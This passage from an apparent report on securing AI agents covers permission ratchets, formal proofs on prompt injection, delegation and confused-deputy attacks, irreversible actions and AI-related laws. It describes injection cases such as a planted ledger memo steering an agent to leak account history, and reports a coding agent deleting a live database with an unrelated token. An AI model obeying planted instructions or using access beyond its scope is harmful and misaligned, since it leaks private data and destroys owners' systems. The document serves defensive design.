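Silverlock's Agent Access Model, published by Cloudflare in August 2026, focuses more on choosing which events reduce permissions and what each event's consequences are. It calls its permission ratchet the Trust Ratchet, though "trust" here means only what the run is still allowed to do.

The system sets the agent's capability ceiling at dispatch, when the task starts. Each type of task has an approved template listing the capabilities it needs. From that list, the system keeps only the capabilities held by both the agent's own service and the person or service starting the task, then applies the data owners' policies. If a template includes the payroll table but the person who starts the task may not read it, the agent can't read it either. The agent also gets a credential that expires no later than the task does. The harness holds the key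 needed to use the credential, and the model never receives that key.

The policy also lists the protected events in advance, with the capabilities that each event removes. A typical one is the arrival of sensitive data. When a tool call returns such data, the system does the following:

1. The harness holds the response back from the model.
2. The system records the smaller set of capabilities in a shared store, which accepts only one update at a time.
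3. Every enforcement point, including the harness and the network controls, stops using the old set, clears its cached decisions and confirms the new set. The harness cancels or finishes calls already under way, and the network controls close or recheck open connections.
4. The harness releases the data to the model once all the confirmations have arrived.

If a confirmation is missing or late, or anything else goes wrong, the model doesn't get the data. Engineers call this failing closed.

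The order matters because an agent can have several calls running at once. If the harness released a customer table first and closed the network afterwards, a script already running could send the table out before the network closed. The drawback is that a fault in the shared store would stop every task that needs protected data, including tasks that nobody is attacking.

### The ledger example

The finance agent from the first section, which checks a payment processor's report against two ledgers, shows the whole process. Every night, a scheduler starts the task with a time limit of ten minutes and these capabilities:

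| Capability | At dispatch | After the report arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the report from the processor | Yes | No |
| Read the two ledgers | Yes | Yes |
| Open a support case with the processor | Yes | No |
| Post a summary in the finance channel | Yes | Yes |

The agent fetches the report. The policy classifies it as protected, so the harness holds it until every enforcement point has switched to the right-hand column. The model then receives the report and reads the ledgers, one of which contains the planted memo about attaching the account history to a support case. The model attempts the support call, and the harness blocks it. If the agent tries to connect directly to the same address, the network blocks that separately, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the harness still has to get past the network controls. The system logs both blocked attempts.

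The finance channel is still open, and an agent could hide account details in an ordinary message, so the design doesn't let the agent write messages there. A trusted program checks the result against a fixed format that allows a status and some totals but no free text. It then stores the result and gives the agent an identifier. The posting tool accepts only that identifier and always posts to the same channel. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a format that allows too much, an approved destination that an attacker controls, or any path that the enforcement points don't cover.

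Even a human administrator cannot restore the support capability during the run. Nobody can avoid the restriction by passing the data to a new task, because the report keeps its classification when it enters as an input. The new task starts with the restricted set of capabilities unless someone with the authority to lower the classification has done so.

Silverlock calls the model a reference architecture, meaning a description of the parts and what each must guarantee, and reports no measurements. The argument for the design is good, but a team that builds it would have to find out for itself how many attacks it blocks, how many tasks it breaks and how much time is lost while the harness waits for confirmations.

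### What a proof adds

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) used the proof-checking software Isabelle/HOL to prove that a related ratchet works. In this version, the agent loses tools when it receives untrusted content, such as an email from a stranger, rather than when it receives private data.

The proof needs a definition of "secure" that allows some disclosure, because a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to reveal when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys planted instructions. The agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can tell two values of the user's data apart through the agent, the attacker could also do so through the reference agent. The calendar assistant passes when it reveals free times, because a genuine meeting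 request would get the same information from the reference agent. It fails if a planted instruction makes it also send a password reset code, because no email would get that code from the reference agent.

The main theorem covers a monitor that removes every tool a planted instruction could call, does so at the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back. Under such a monitor, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The idea behind the proof is simple. The monitor silently denies each planted call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would also have shown. The theorem has several conditions:

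- Each planted instruction leads to a single tool call, not to a whole program.
- The model's decisions about when to obey don't depend on the secret data or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted content goes through the monitor.

Three small examples show why the sending tool has to be removed early. In each, an agent that can send messages plans to read an email, read a secret and give up the sending tool. If it gives up the tool last, an instruction planted in the email can make it send the secret. If it gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the secret is safe, but the instruction can still make it send private data it remembers from an earlier session. The agent is safe against every planted call only if it gives up the tool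 before reading the email. In Cloudflare's design, the harness likewise closes the outbound paths before it releases the data.

The study also supports restoring permissions only when a new task starts. An assistant that handles one email after another needs its sending tool back each time. Dongol shows that returning it in the same session causes a leak, because the previous email is still in the model's context and the model may follow its instructions later. Returning the tool is safe in a fresh session that clears everything the model retained from the untrusted content, provided the model doesn't keep obeying planted instructions forever.

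The biggest limitation is that the agents in the study follow a plan that a trusted planner sets before they read anything untrusted. The study excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because there is no plan to compare those calls with. Most coding agents work that way, including the one on the export ticket. For them, the theorem is a good reason to remove tools early, but not a guarantee.

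Like the safety properties described earlier, relative security doesn't measure usefulness, so a monitor that denies every call satisfies it. Refusals can also leak information. In one of Dongol's examples, a planted instruction gets the agent to try a tool that a private setting either allows or forbids. An attacker who can see the error message learns the setting.

A thief needs private data, an agent that obeys instructions planted in untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Blocking outbound access when either the private data or the untrusted text arrives should be enough, as long as the block takes effect before the agent has both. The better trigger probably depends on the job. If untrusted text were the trigger, an agent that answers customers' emails would lose its ability to reply at the first email, so private data is the more practical choice. An agent that works with private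 records all day but rarely opens a web page would keep more of its tools if the trigger were untrusted text.

### Older forms of the rule

Computer scientists have been building one-way rules on access since at least the 1960s. In 1969, Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described a shared computer for classified work. For each job, the system recorded the highest classification of any file the job had opened:

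new record = max(old record, classification of the file)

Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that shows how full a bathtub has been. When the job created a file, the system gave that file the recorded classification. A job that had opened a Secret file and then a Confidential one would create Secret files from then on, even if it wrote nothing sensitive in them.

The high-water mark only rises, but it doesn't shrink the job's own access. After opening the Secret file, the job could still open anything its clearance allowed. The mark restricts who can read the output, whereas a permission ratchet restricts what the agent can do. For the export ticket, a high-water mark would let the agent keep writing notes after it opened the customer records, but only people allowed to see those records could read the notes. This is less disruptive than removing tools, but it works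 only where something checks the label, which an outside forum wouldn't do.

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives a mathematical version of the rule that a financial analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitors. The policy groups competing companies into classes, and each analyst may open the files of at most one company in each class. A new analyst can open the files of Bank A, Oil Company A or Oil Company B. Once she has opened Oil Company A's files, she can no longer open Oil Company B's, but she can still open Bank A's because it doesn't compete with an oil company.

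The analyst's permissions only shrink, but the analyst decides how, so nobody has to assign analysts to companies in advance. A software agency with two competing clients could apply the same rule to its coding agents. However, Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, so five competing carmakers require five analysts.

The analysts also need a rule for writing. An analyst with access to Oil Company A and Bank A could copy the oil company's secrets into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B might read them. Brewer and Nash therefore allow writing to one company's files only if the writer can't read another company's confidential data. Kessler (1992) observed in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that under this rule a user could write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler proposed instead to build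 further walls as information spreads, so that permissions still only shrink, but in smaller steps.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, put the one-way rule into the credential itself. A macaroon is an access token to which any holder can add restrictions, but from which a recipient can't remove them. It relies on a keyed fingerprint, which software computes from a text and a secret key. Each new fingerprint uses the previous one as its key:

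```
F0 = fingerprint(server's secret key, token number)
F1 = fingerprint(F0, "only ticket 214")
F2 = fingerprint(F1, "read only")
```

The holder passes on the token number, the two restrictions and F2. The recipient would need F1 to delete "read only", and there is no practical way to calculate F1 from F2. The server has the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result. It then applies every restriction on the list.

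Macaroons are tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting the server, which makes them convenient for giving someone else limited access. But an agent that adds a "read only" restriction can keep a copy of the earlier token and still use it with its original permissions. To ensure that permissions only shrink, the harness would have to hold the tokens itself and discard the wider one when a protected event occurs.

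### Handing work to a second agent

Agents often delegate part of a task to another agent. If the second agent starts with a full set of permissions, the first can use it to do things it is no longer allowed to do itself. For example, the export ticket's agent could open the customer records, lose permission to post on the forum, and then ask a new agent to post the records there.

A partial repair is to require the second agent to start with a subset of the permissions the first agent has at that moment. The library behind *AI permissions that only shrink* does something like this, since child agents inherit the parent's restrictions. But inheritance doesn't cover a second agent that started before the first agent's permissions shrank. Suppose the first agent delegates the forum questions at the beginning, opens the records an hour later, and then sends the second agent a message quoting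 them. The second agent can still post because it copied its permissions before the protected event.

Silverlock avoids this by attaching permissions to the task. All the agents working on one task share a ceiling and a current set of capabilities, and when one of them reads protected data, they all lose the same capabilities. Brewer and Nash similarly apply their wall to the human user and not to each program, because otherwise an analyst could open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another.

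Delegation is harder when the second agent already exists and has its own permissions. An agent without email access might get an email agent to send a message using the email agent's own legitimate permission. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an Android app that isn't allowed to read the phone's location but gets it through the settings app.

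SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database, records how information moves between them, and checks the whole path before allowing a call. In its developers' tests, none of the attacks succeeded, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well SEAgent would work against an attacker who had studied it for gaps. Its permissions also don't strictly only shrink, because its rules can let the user approve a call instead of blocking it.

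An agent may also work for more than one person on the same task. Silverlock gives the example of an agent shared by Alice, who is allowed to see revenue figures, and Bob, who isn't. If the agent keeps only the capabilities that both have, it can't help Alice with revenue. If it keeps all of Alice's, it may repeat the figures to Bob. Starting a separate task for each person works, but the agent loses the shared context that made it useful to the team. Silverlock describes the general problem as unsolved.

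### Permissions that outlive the consent behind them

A ratchet lasts for one task, but many agents keep credentials, schedules and memories between tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to such agents. The problems it describes include tokens that still work after the user's consent has ended, and permissions granted for one operation that the agent reuses for another. For example, a user might let an agent read their calendar to plan a single trip, and the agent might still have access a year later.

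The shrinking-set rule doesn't prevent this, because an agent that keeps the same capabilities all year never breaks it. Ding and colleagues propose a stricter condition, under which a permission may narrow over time but never silently widen again, and each action needs authority that is still current when the agent acts. A scheduled payment that someone approved last week would need another check before it goes out today.

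Permissions can be made to lapse in several ways. In one design, a delegated agent loses its authority within a fixed time after its parent agent stops running, so it can't carry on indefinitely after the operator shuts the parent down. Another design limits the number of operations instead of the time, because a fast agent can do a great deal in the minute before a token expires. A permission can also become wider in practice, even if nobody edits it, when a tool's provider changes what the tool does. To prevent this, one design ties each permission to a signed description of the tool, and the permission lapses when the description changes.

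Old permissions can also return through saved copies of an agent's progress, which harnesses often keep so that they can restart the agent after a crash. Ding and colleagues warn that a restarted agent may repeat its calls in slightly different form and use an approval a second time. A restart could also undo a permission ratchet if the harness restored a list of capabilities from before the protected event. The harness should therefore store the list of removed capabilities separately from anything it restores.

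Research on these problems is thin. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues collected, only 72 deal with authority, and 27 include any way to roll back an agent's state. They describe the collection as a map of the field, not a complete count, so the exact shares mean little. They found little work on withdrawing a permission all the way down a chain of delegated agents.

### Harmless work that the ratchet refuses

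In the ledger example, the design blocks some harmless work. The agent has the support capability so that it can tell the processor about certain exceptions, but it loses that capability when the report arrives, before it can compare the report with the ledgers and find a discrepancy. It can still use the capability if the report never arrives. If it finds a missing payment, it can only note the problem in its summary and leave the rest to a human or a new task.

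Coarse restrictions can make an agent much less useful. In tests by Ji and colleagues, IsolateGPT, which keeps each tool in a separate compartment, lowered task success by up to 34%. IsolateGPT isn't a ratchet, and the figure comes from the makers of a competing system, but the result suggests that much useful work depends on moving information between tools. A later section covers these drawbacks more generally.

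Silverlock's Grant Review Loop compares each task template with the logs of its past runs. If agents have completed many tasks without using a permission, the system proposes removing it. If the same refusal keeps occurring in tasks that fail, and the request fits the template and the data's owner supports it, the system proposes adding the refused permission. A human policy owner decides, and any change applies only to future tasks.

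A human is needed because the logs can be misleading. An attacker can make an agent repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a permission that nobody has used for months may exist for a rare emergency. Keeping the current task unchanged also prevents planted text from getting the agent more access while it is running.

The review works best for tasks that run often from the same template, like the nightly reconciliation, where one failed run can improve the next few hundred. It does little for a one-off task, whose template may never be used again. The reviewer also sees uneven evidence, because the logs record every harmless task the ratchet stopped as a failure but rarely show whether a refused call would have leaked anything. A reviewer who goes by the number of complaints will tend to widen the template's permissions a little each time.

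The reviewer has a middle option between restoring the reconciliation agent's support capability and leaving it out. The new template could keep a narrower version open after the report arrives, in which the agent picks a transaction number and one of five standard problems from a list. An honest agent could then report the missing payment, but an agent misled by a planted memo would have no field for the account history.

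## Which decisions are irreversible enough to reserve

The export ticket's agent can send its ticket to review too early, but a human can send it back. Other agents delete data, pay invoices and write to customers. A team that held every such action for approval would give its reviewers more requests than they could handle, so it has to choose which actions to reserve, and the best reason to reserve one is that nobody can undo it.

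### What undoing takes

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect, or if undoing it costs about as much as the harm itself. Most actions fall short of that. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could reverse it if they tried. For an agent's actions, the degree depends on the time and money that undoing takes, on whether other people have to cooperate, and on whether anyone notices the mistake in time:

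| Action | Time | Money | Cooperation | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a paragraph in a document that keeps old versions | Seconds | None | None | Likely, if colleagues read it |
| Delete a live database that has a copy elsewhere | Hours | Lost business | Perhaps the hosting company | Within minutes |
| Delete an archive that people open once a year | Minutes at first, impossible later | The value of the archive | Perhaps the hosting company | Perhaps not for months |
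| Pay the wrong supplier | Days or weeks | Up to the full payment | The supplier or a bank | When someone checks the accounts |
| Publish customers' medical records | Impossible | Compensation | Everyone who copied them | Often after others have copied them |

One bad entry in a row can be enough. The archive is easy to restore during a grace period, but that period will probably end before anyone misses the data.

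The size of the harm matters too. An agent can't take back a clumsy greeting once colleagues have read it, but the harm is too small to require human approval.

### The PocketOS deletion

A team can't tell from a command's name whether it is reversible, because the same command can be undone in one system but not in another. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24 and identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6.

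The agent was working on a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. The token was created for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions. Techzine reports that the backups were on the same volume and were deleted with it, and that the most recent restore point was months old.

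The command was just as dangerous for people. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had asked for help after using it to delete the wrong one of two volumes (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that a deletion through the API, the interface for programs, was immediate and permanent. Had the customer used Railway's website instead, they would have had 48 hours to restore the volume.

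As in the Replit case, the data was recoverable. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, even for customers who haven't set up backups. PocketOS got its data back, but the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Mondaq. Reversing the deletion therefore took time and required Railway's cooperation, which a team can't count on when deciding what an agent may do.

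Railway then changed the API to delay every volume deletion by 48 hours, as on the website. It also delayed the deletion of the backups. Abdelwahab adds that Railway already offered tokens with narrower permissions, but its setup page hadn't made clear which one to choose, so the company planned to review that page.

The new delay doesn't cover every way of destroying the same data. After the change, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026) reported that a command inside the database had erased a business's bookings, customers and financial records. The volume was intact, so Railway had no volume deletion to reverse. According to the accepted answer on Railway's forum, the company couldn't roll back individual database commands unless the customer had made backups.

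| How the data was lost | Could the customer undo it? |
|---|---|
| Volume deleted on the website | Yes, within 48 hours |
| Volume deleted through the API, before the change | No |
| Volume deleted through the API, after the change | Yes, within 48 hours |
| Tables erased by a command inside the database | Only with backups |

A team that reserved "delete volume" for humans would miss the last row. It has to list the data it must not lose, then find every operation that can destroy that data.

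### The value of waiting

If an action is irreversible, waiting can be the better choice even when acting now has a positive expected value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this argument in environmental economics. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with a tract of land that someone can develop now, develop later or preserve. Development is permanent, and its future benefits are uncertain until later. Someone who preserves the land now can still decide whether to develop it once they have better information.

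The same reasoning applies to an agent that finds some old storage. Deleting it would save $100 a month for a year. There is a 5% chance that someone needs the data, in which case its loss costs $10,000. Suppose the team can find out by waiting one month:

- **Delete now:** the team saves $1,200 and has an expected loss of 5% × $10,000 = $500. The result is worth $700.
- **Wait a month:** with a probability of 95%, nobody needs the data and the team saves $100 a month for the remaining 11 months. Otherwise it keeps the data and saves nothing. The result is worth 0.95 × $1,100 = $1,045.

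Waiting is better by $345, although deleting now looks like a good deal by itself. Fisher's formula shows where the gain comes from. The value of keeping the choice open is

E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

where E stands for the expected value. In the first term, the team chooses after it learns whether anyone needs the data, which gives $1,045. In the second, it has to choose without learning anything. Deleting after a month would then be worth $1,100 − $500 = $600 and keeping the data would be worth nothing, so it would delete. The difference is $445. Subtracting the $100 that the team pays for the extra month of storage leaves the $345.

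Keeping the choice open never has negative value, because a team that learns more can still make the choice it would have made otherwise. Fisher also points out that the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. A team that cares only about average profit should still wait here.

Deleting now has a positive expected value if the chance that someone needs the data is below 12%, but waiting for an answer is better if that chance is above about 1.1%. An agent that deletes whenever the expected value is positive would therefore make the wrong choice in every case between those two figures. If the answer took five months to arrive, though, the team would do better to delete the data immediately.

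Waiting is worthwhile only if the team learns something. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that in the original model, the information arrives with time whatever the decision maker does. But with old storage, a month may pass without anyone thinking about the data. In this example, deleting now is better unless the month reveals at least about 22% of the cases in which someone needs the data.

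A team can find out what depends on the data by taking it offline without destroying it. Programs that need it then fail, and somebody complains. This may disrupt work for a while, but the team can put the data back.

The same condition applies to human approval. If an agent's proposed deletion waits a day for a reviewer who knows no more than the agent and doesn't ask anyone, the team loses a day without learning anything.

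### Moving an action out of the reserved class

Engineers can often make an action reversible, so that the agent may take it without asking. The usual method for deletions is soft deletion, in which the system hides the data or marks it for removal and destroys it later. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps for a volume:

1. The system records a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
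2. It emails the project's administrators.
3. It waits for someone to cancel.
4. If someone cancels, it restores the volume.
5. If nobody does, it destroys the data.

If the process fails with an error, the system clears the deletion time and reports the failure. But in the published code, the system deleted the volume immediately if a request didn't ask for the delay or didn't record which user had made it, so missing information led to the less reversible result. For agents, deletion should be delayed by default and immediate only when a human explicitly asks for it.

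Soft deletion doesn't pass the reachability test from earlier, because the agent schedules the deletion and a timer completes it without any human decision. People can object only if they notice in time, which is weaker than reserving the decision for them. *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026) records that when a Railway user accidentally deleted a volume in May 2026, the company's support bot pointed them to a restoration link in their email and suggested checking the spam folder. If an agent deletes something on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening. An agent that also manages the inbox might archive the warning.

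A guard could therefore check the protection before it lets a deletion through:

```
before the agent deletes data:
    window = restore period, read from the storage service
    if window is missing or unknown:                    hold for a human
    if the agent can shorten it or delete the backups:  hold for a human
    if it is shorter than the data's notice period:     hold for a human
    otherwise:                                          allow
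```

The notice period is the team's estimate of how long it would take someone to miss the data. It might be an hour for a live database and a year for tax records. A long window means the team keeps paying for storage and holds sensitive data longer than intended.

Snapshots, saved copies of a system at one moment, protect against changes as well as deletions. IT Brew describes a "rewind" feature, released by the security company Rubrik in August 2025, that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Restoring a snapshot discards any legitimate work done since it was taken. With a snapshot every six hours, a team loses three hours of work on average and six at worst. Snapshots have to be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, or the agent can delete them along with the original.

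Drafts are useful when a human has to take the final step. On Railway's website, changes to a project collect in a list and take effect only when someone deploys them. That person can discard individual changes first. An agent can also write twenty emails to customers and leave them unsent. The decision to send them is still reserved for a human, but the agent can do and redo all the earlier work without asking.

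### What stays irreversible

These methods work as long as the effects stay within systems the team controls. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's systems are harder to undo.

Holding an agent's emails for ten minutes before they go out can give someone time to stop a mistake. But once a customer has read a wrong price, the company can only send a correction, and the customer may already have ordered based on the first message.

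A team can sometimes recover a payment, but only if the recipient or a bank cooperates. A fraudster won't return the money, and an honest supplier may take weeks. Reserving payments above a certain amount is a sensible start, though an agent could still make many small ones. The next section covers rules for such sequences.

A leak is easier to contain when the secret can be replaced. A team that leaks a password can change it, which makes the leaked copy useless, although the team can't undo whatever someone did with the password in the meantime. But nobody can replace a customer's medical history, so the decision to send confidential records outside the company usually belongs with a human, even when the agent is nearly always right about who should receive them.

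Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If an agent prepares a bid but the reviewer approves it an hour after the deadline, the opportunity is lost. So when a missed deadline would do more harm than a wrong action, the team should have a second reviewer on call or let the agent act within tight limits.

### Choosing the safe direction

A one-way rule also requires the team to decide which direction is safe for the agent to take alone. This is usually easy for stored data, because the team can keep the data now and delete it later. It is harder for decisions about people, because either direction can do harm.

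A payment company that lets an agent flag accounts as suspicious but allows only humans to clear them can still cause irreversible harm if each flag freezes the account. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 accounts are fraudulent. The agent flags 90 of those, along with 2% of the 9,900 legitimate accounts, which is another 198. More than two thirds of the 288 flagged customers have done nothing wrong. If the staff can review 20 accounts a day, the last customer waits three working weeks. Clearing the account then restores access to the money, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

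As with the progress figure, the agent can't correct its own mistake. For example, it can't remove a flag after it finds a document that explains a suspicious payment.

The company could let a flag put an account in a queue without freezing it. It could also let each freeze expire after three days unless a human confirms it. Honest customers would get their money back sooner, but so would most of the fraudsters. Staff could review only 60 of the 288 accounts in three days, including about 19 of the 90 fraudulent ones if they reviewed them in random order. The better rule depends on how much a fraudulent account costs compared with freezing an honest one.

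The company that chooses the rule bears most of the losses from fraud, while its customers bear most of the harm from a wrong freeze. A company that considers only its own losses will tend to let the agent freeze accounts freely. Health insurers and employers face a similar conflict of interest, and California has passed laws that require a human to make certain decisions against patients and workers.

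### California's rule on denials of medical care

California's Senate Bill 1120, enacted in September 2024, applies when a health plan or health insurer decides whether care that a doctor has requested is medically necessary. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), AI and other software tools "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care wholly or partly on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health care professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. They must consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances.

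The ban doesn't cover every refusal. Software could presumably still reject a request because the patient's policy had expired, since that isn't a judgment of medical necessity.

The law treats approvals differently, at least for people. Anyone on a health plan's staff may approve a request, but only a licensed professional may deny or modify one on medical grounds. The text is less clear on whether software may approve requests by itself. The ban lists only denials, delays and modifications, which suggests that it may. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, and an approval could count as one. That sentence refers back to the provision on human denials and modifications, so it seems more likely that it doesn't cover approvals. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software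 Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both sentences without settling the point.

As introduced, the bill treated approvals and denials alike. It would have required a physician to supervise AI tools that informed decisions to "approve, modify, or deny" requests, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The final version treats them differently, and there is a good argument for doing so. A denial by software overrules a clinician who has seen the patient, while an approval leaves that clinician's decision in place. A wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, though unnecessary treatment can also harm the patient.

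An appeal can reverse a health insurance denial, but patients rarely file one. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) quotes the bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, who said that US insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them. With so few appeals, an insurer can't assume that they will catch its mistakes. The figure doesn't show how many patients wrongly went without care, because it covers denials of all kinds, many of them probably correct.

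The law also makes a wrong denial easier to contest. A written denial to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, and the patient must receive the reasons and instructions for filing a complaint. The law sets deadlines for the human decision as well. For care that hasn't been given yet, the plan normally has five business days after receiving the information it needs, or at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. If the plan needs more information or an expert's opinion, it must explain this in writing and give an expected decision date.

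### California's rule on firing

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on July 1, 2027. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) summarizes it as requiring a human to make the decision to fire someone. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is more limited. It sets two rules for disciplining or firing an employee:

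- An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated decision system, which includes software that produces a score, classification or recommendation.
- If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, it must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) describes a case in which software that checks time cards might report that an employee is often absent. A human then reads the employee's file and finds that they are on protected leave, so the employer can't use the report to discipline or fire them.

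The human reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work, but the law also allows the data that the software used. A reviewer who checks only that data might confirm a wrong conclusion if the time cards are wrong.

The law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. An employer could claim that a score was only one of several factors, in which case the law doesn't require a human to corroborate it. But once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

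The law reserves fewer decisions for humans than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Software may still reject a job applicant by itself under the new law's human-review rule. The applicant may never find out why, so a wrongful rejection is harder to notice than a wrongful firing.

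An employee who loses their job primarily because of such a system must receive a written notice. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name a contact for questions. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system used, which gives them a chance to find an error. But the notice arrives with the decision, when they may already have lost their income, so the human check before the decision has to catch most of the mistakes.

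## Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to $500 at a time and holds larger payments for a human to approve. The agent pays one supplier $490 ten times. Every payment is within the limit, so the guard allows all ten, and the supplier receives $4,900 without a human approving any of it. The agent may not have been trying to get around the limit. The supplier might have sent ten invoices, or a software fault might have repeated a single payment.

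Any rule that judges one action at a time has this gap. Lowering the limit to $100 would still let the agent send the same sum in 49 payments. The automation that closed a parent ticket after its last subtask was similar, because nobody had forbidden any of the steps.

### Keeping a running total

The company can repair the rule by having the guard add up what the agent has already paid:

```
before the agent pays a supplier:
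    total = the agent's payments to this supplier this month,
            including any still in progress
    if amount > 500:            hold for a human
    if total + amount > 1000:   hold for a human
    otherwise:                  add amount to total, then pay
```

Two payments bring the total to $980. A third would bring it to $1,470, so the guard holds that payment. Within a month, the agent can raise the total but not reduce it. If the agent could record refunds, it might enter a false one and make room for another payment, so refunds should count only when the bank's records confirm them.

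Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a total of this kind on an agent that shared calendar details. The user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure overall. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that added up the disclosures kept the agent within the limit in every run and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. The test used only one artificial task, and an agent built on a different model never exceeded the limit, so the results show that the repair works but not how often agents need it.

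The company also has to decide what the total covers. If each supplier has a separate total, an agent could still pay $1,000 to each of ten suppliers, so the company needs an overall total as well. If each agent has its own total, several agents can overspend together, like the two in Sterling's example. If the total resets each calendar month, an agent can pay $1,000 on January 31 and another $1,000 on February 1. A total for the last 30 days prevents this, although it falls as old payments drop out. A supplier that appears under two names gets two totals. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping more records doesn't help if the system assigns them to the wrong entity.

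Spending limits in real payment systems have further gaps. The payments company Stripe, in its *Issuing for agents* documentation, gives the example of an agent's card limited to $100 per transaction and $1,000 per month. But according to *Issuing spending controls*, Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort" basis with a delay of up to 30 seconds, and later tips and fees can push a card over its limit. An agent can easily make ten payments in 30 seconds. A team that needs an exact total can keep its own, because Stripe can ask the team's program to approve each charge. If the program doesn't answer within two seconds, Stripe applies the card's ordinary rules by default.

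*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, deals with the delay by counting money it has reserved for unfinished payments. But a "budget" may not be a running total. In *AIP* (2026), a design for credentials that agents pass to one another, a credential can carry a budget of 50 cents, but the program that verifies it doesn't track what the agent has already spent, so the surrounding system has to.

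### Harms without a simple total

US banking law uses a running total for cash but doesn't rely on it alone. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one for reporting purposes if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. A customer could stay under that total by spreading deposits over a week, so the law also forbids "structuring", which means arranging cash transactions to evade the reports, whatever the daily total.

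Structuring depends on the customer's purpose, which the amounts don't reveal. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance for US bank examiners, says a bank shouldn't assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. A busy restaurant might make those deposits. The bank has to look into the customer's history, and a cap on the total wouldn't replace that review.

Other harms come from combining different actions, so there is no running total to check. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent diagnosing a software fault. The agent may change either the version of the code that is ready to deploy or where user traffic goes, but doing both can put unreviewed code in front of customers. Whether the second change is safe depends on the first, so a list of permitted actions that ignores what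 the agent has already done will either allow the harmful combination or block a change that is safe on its own.

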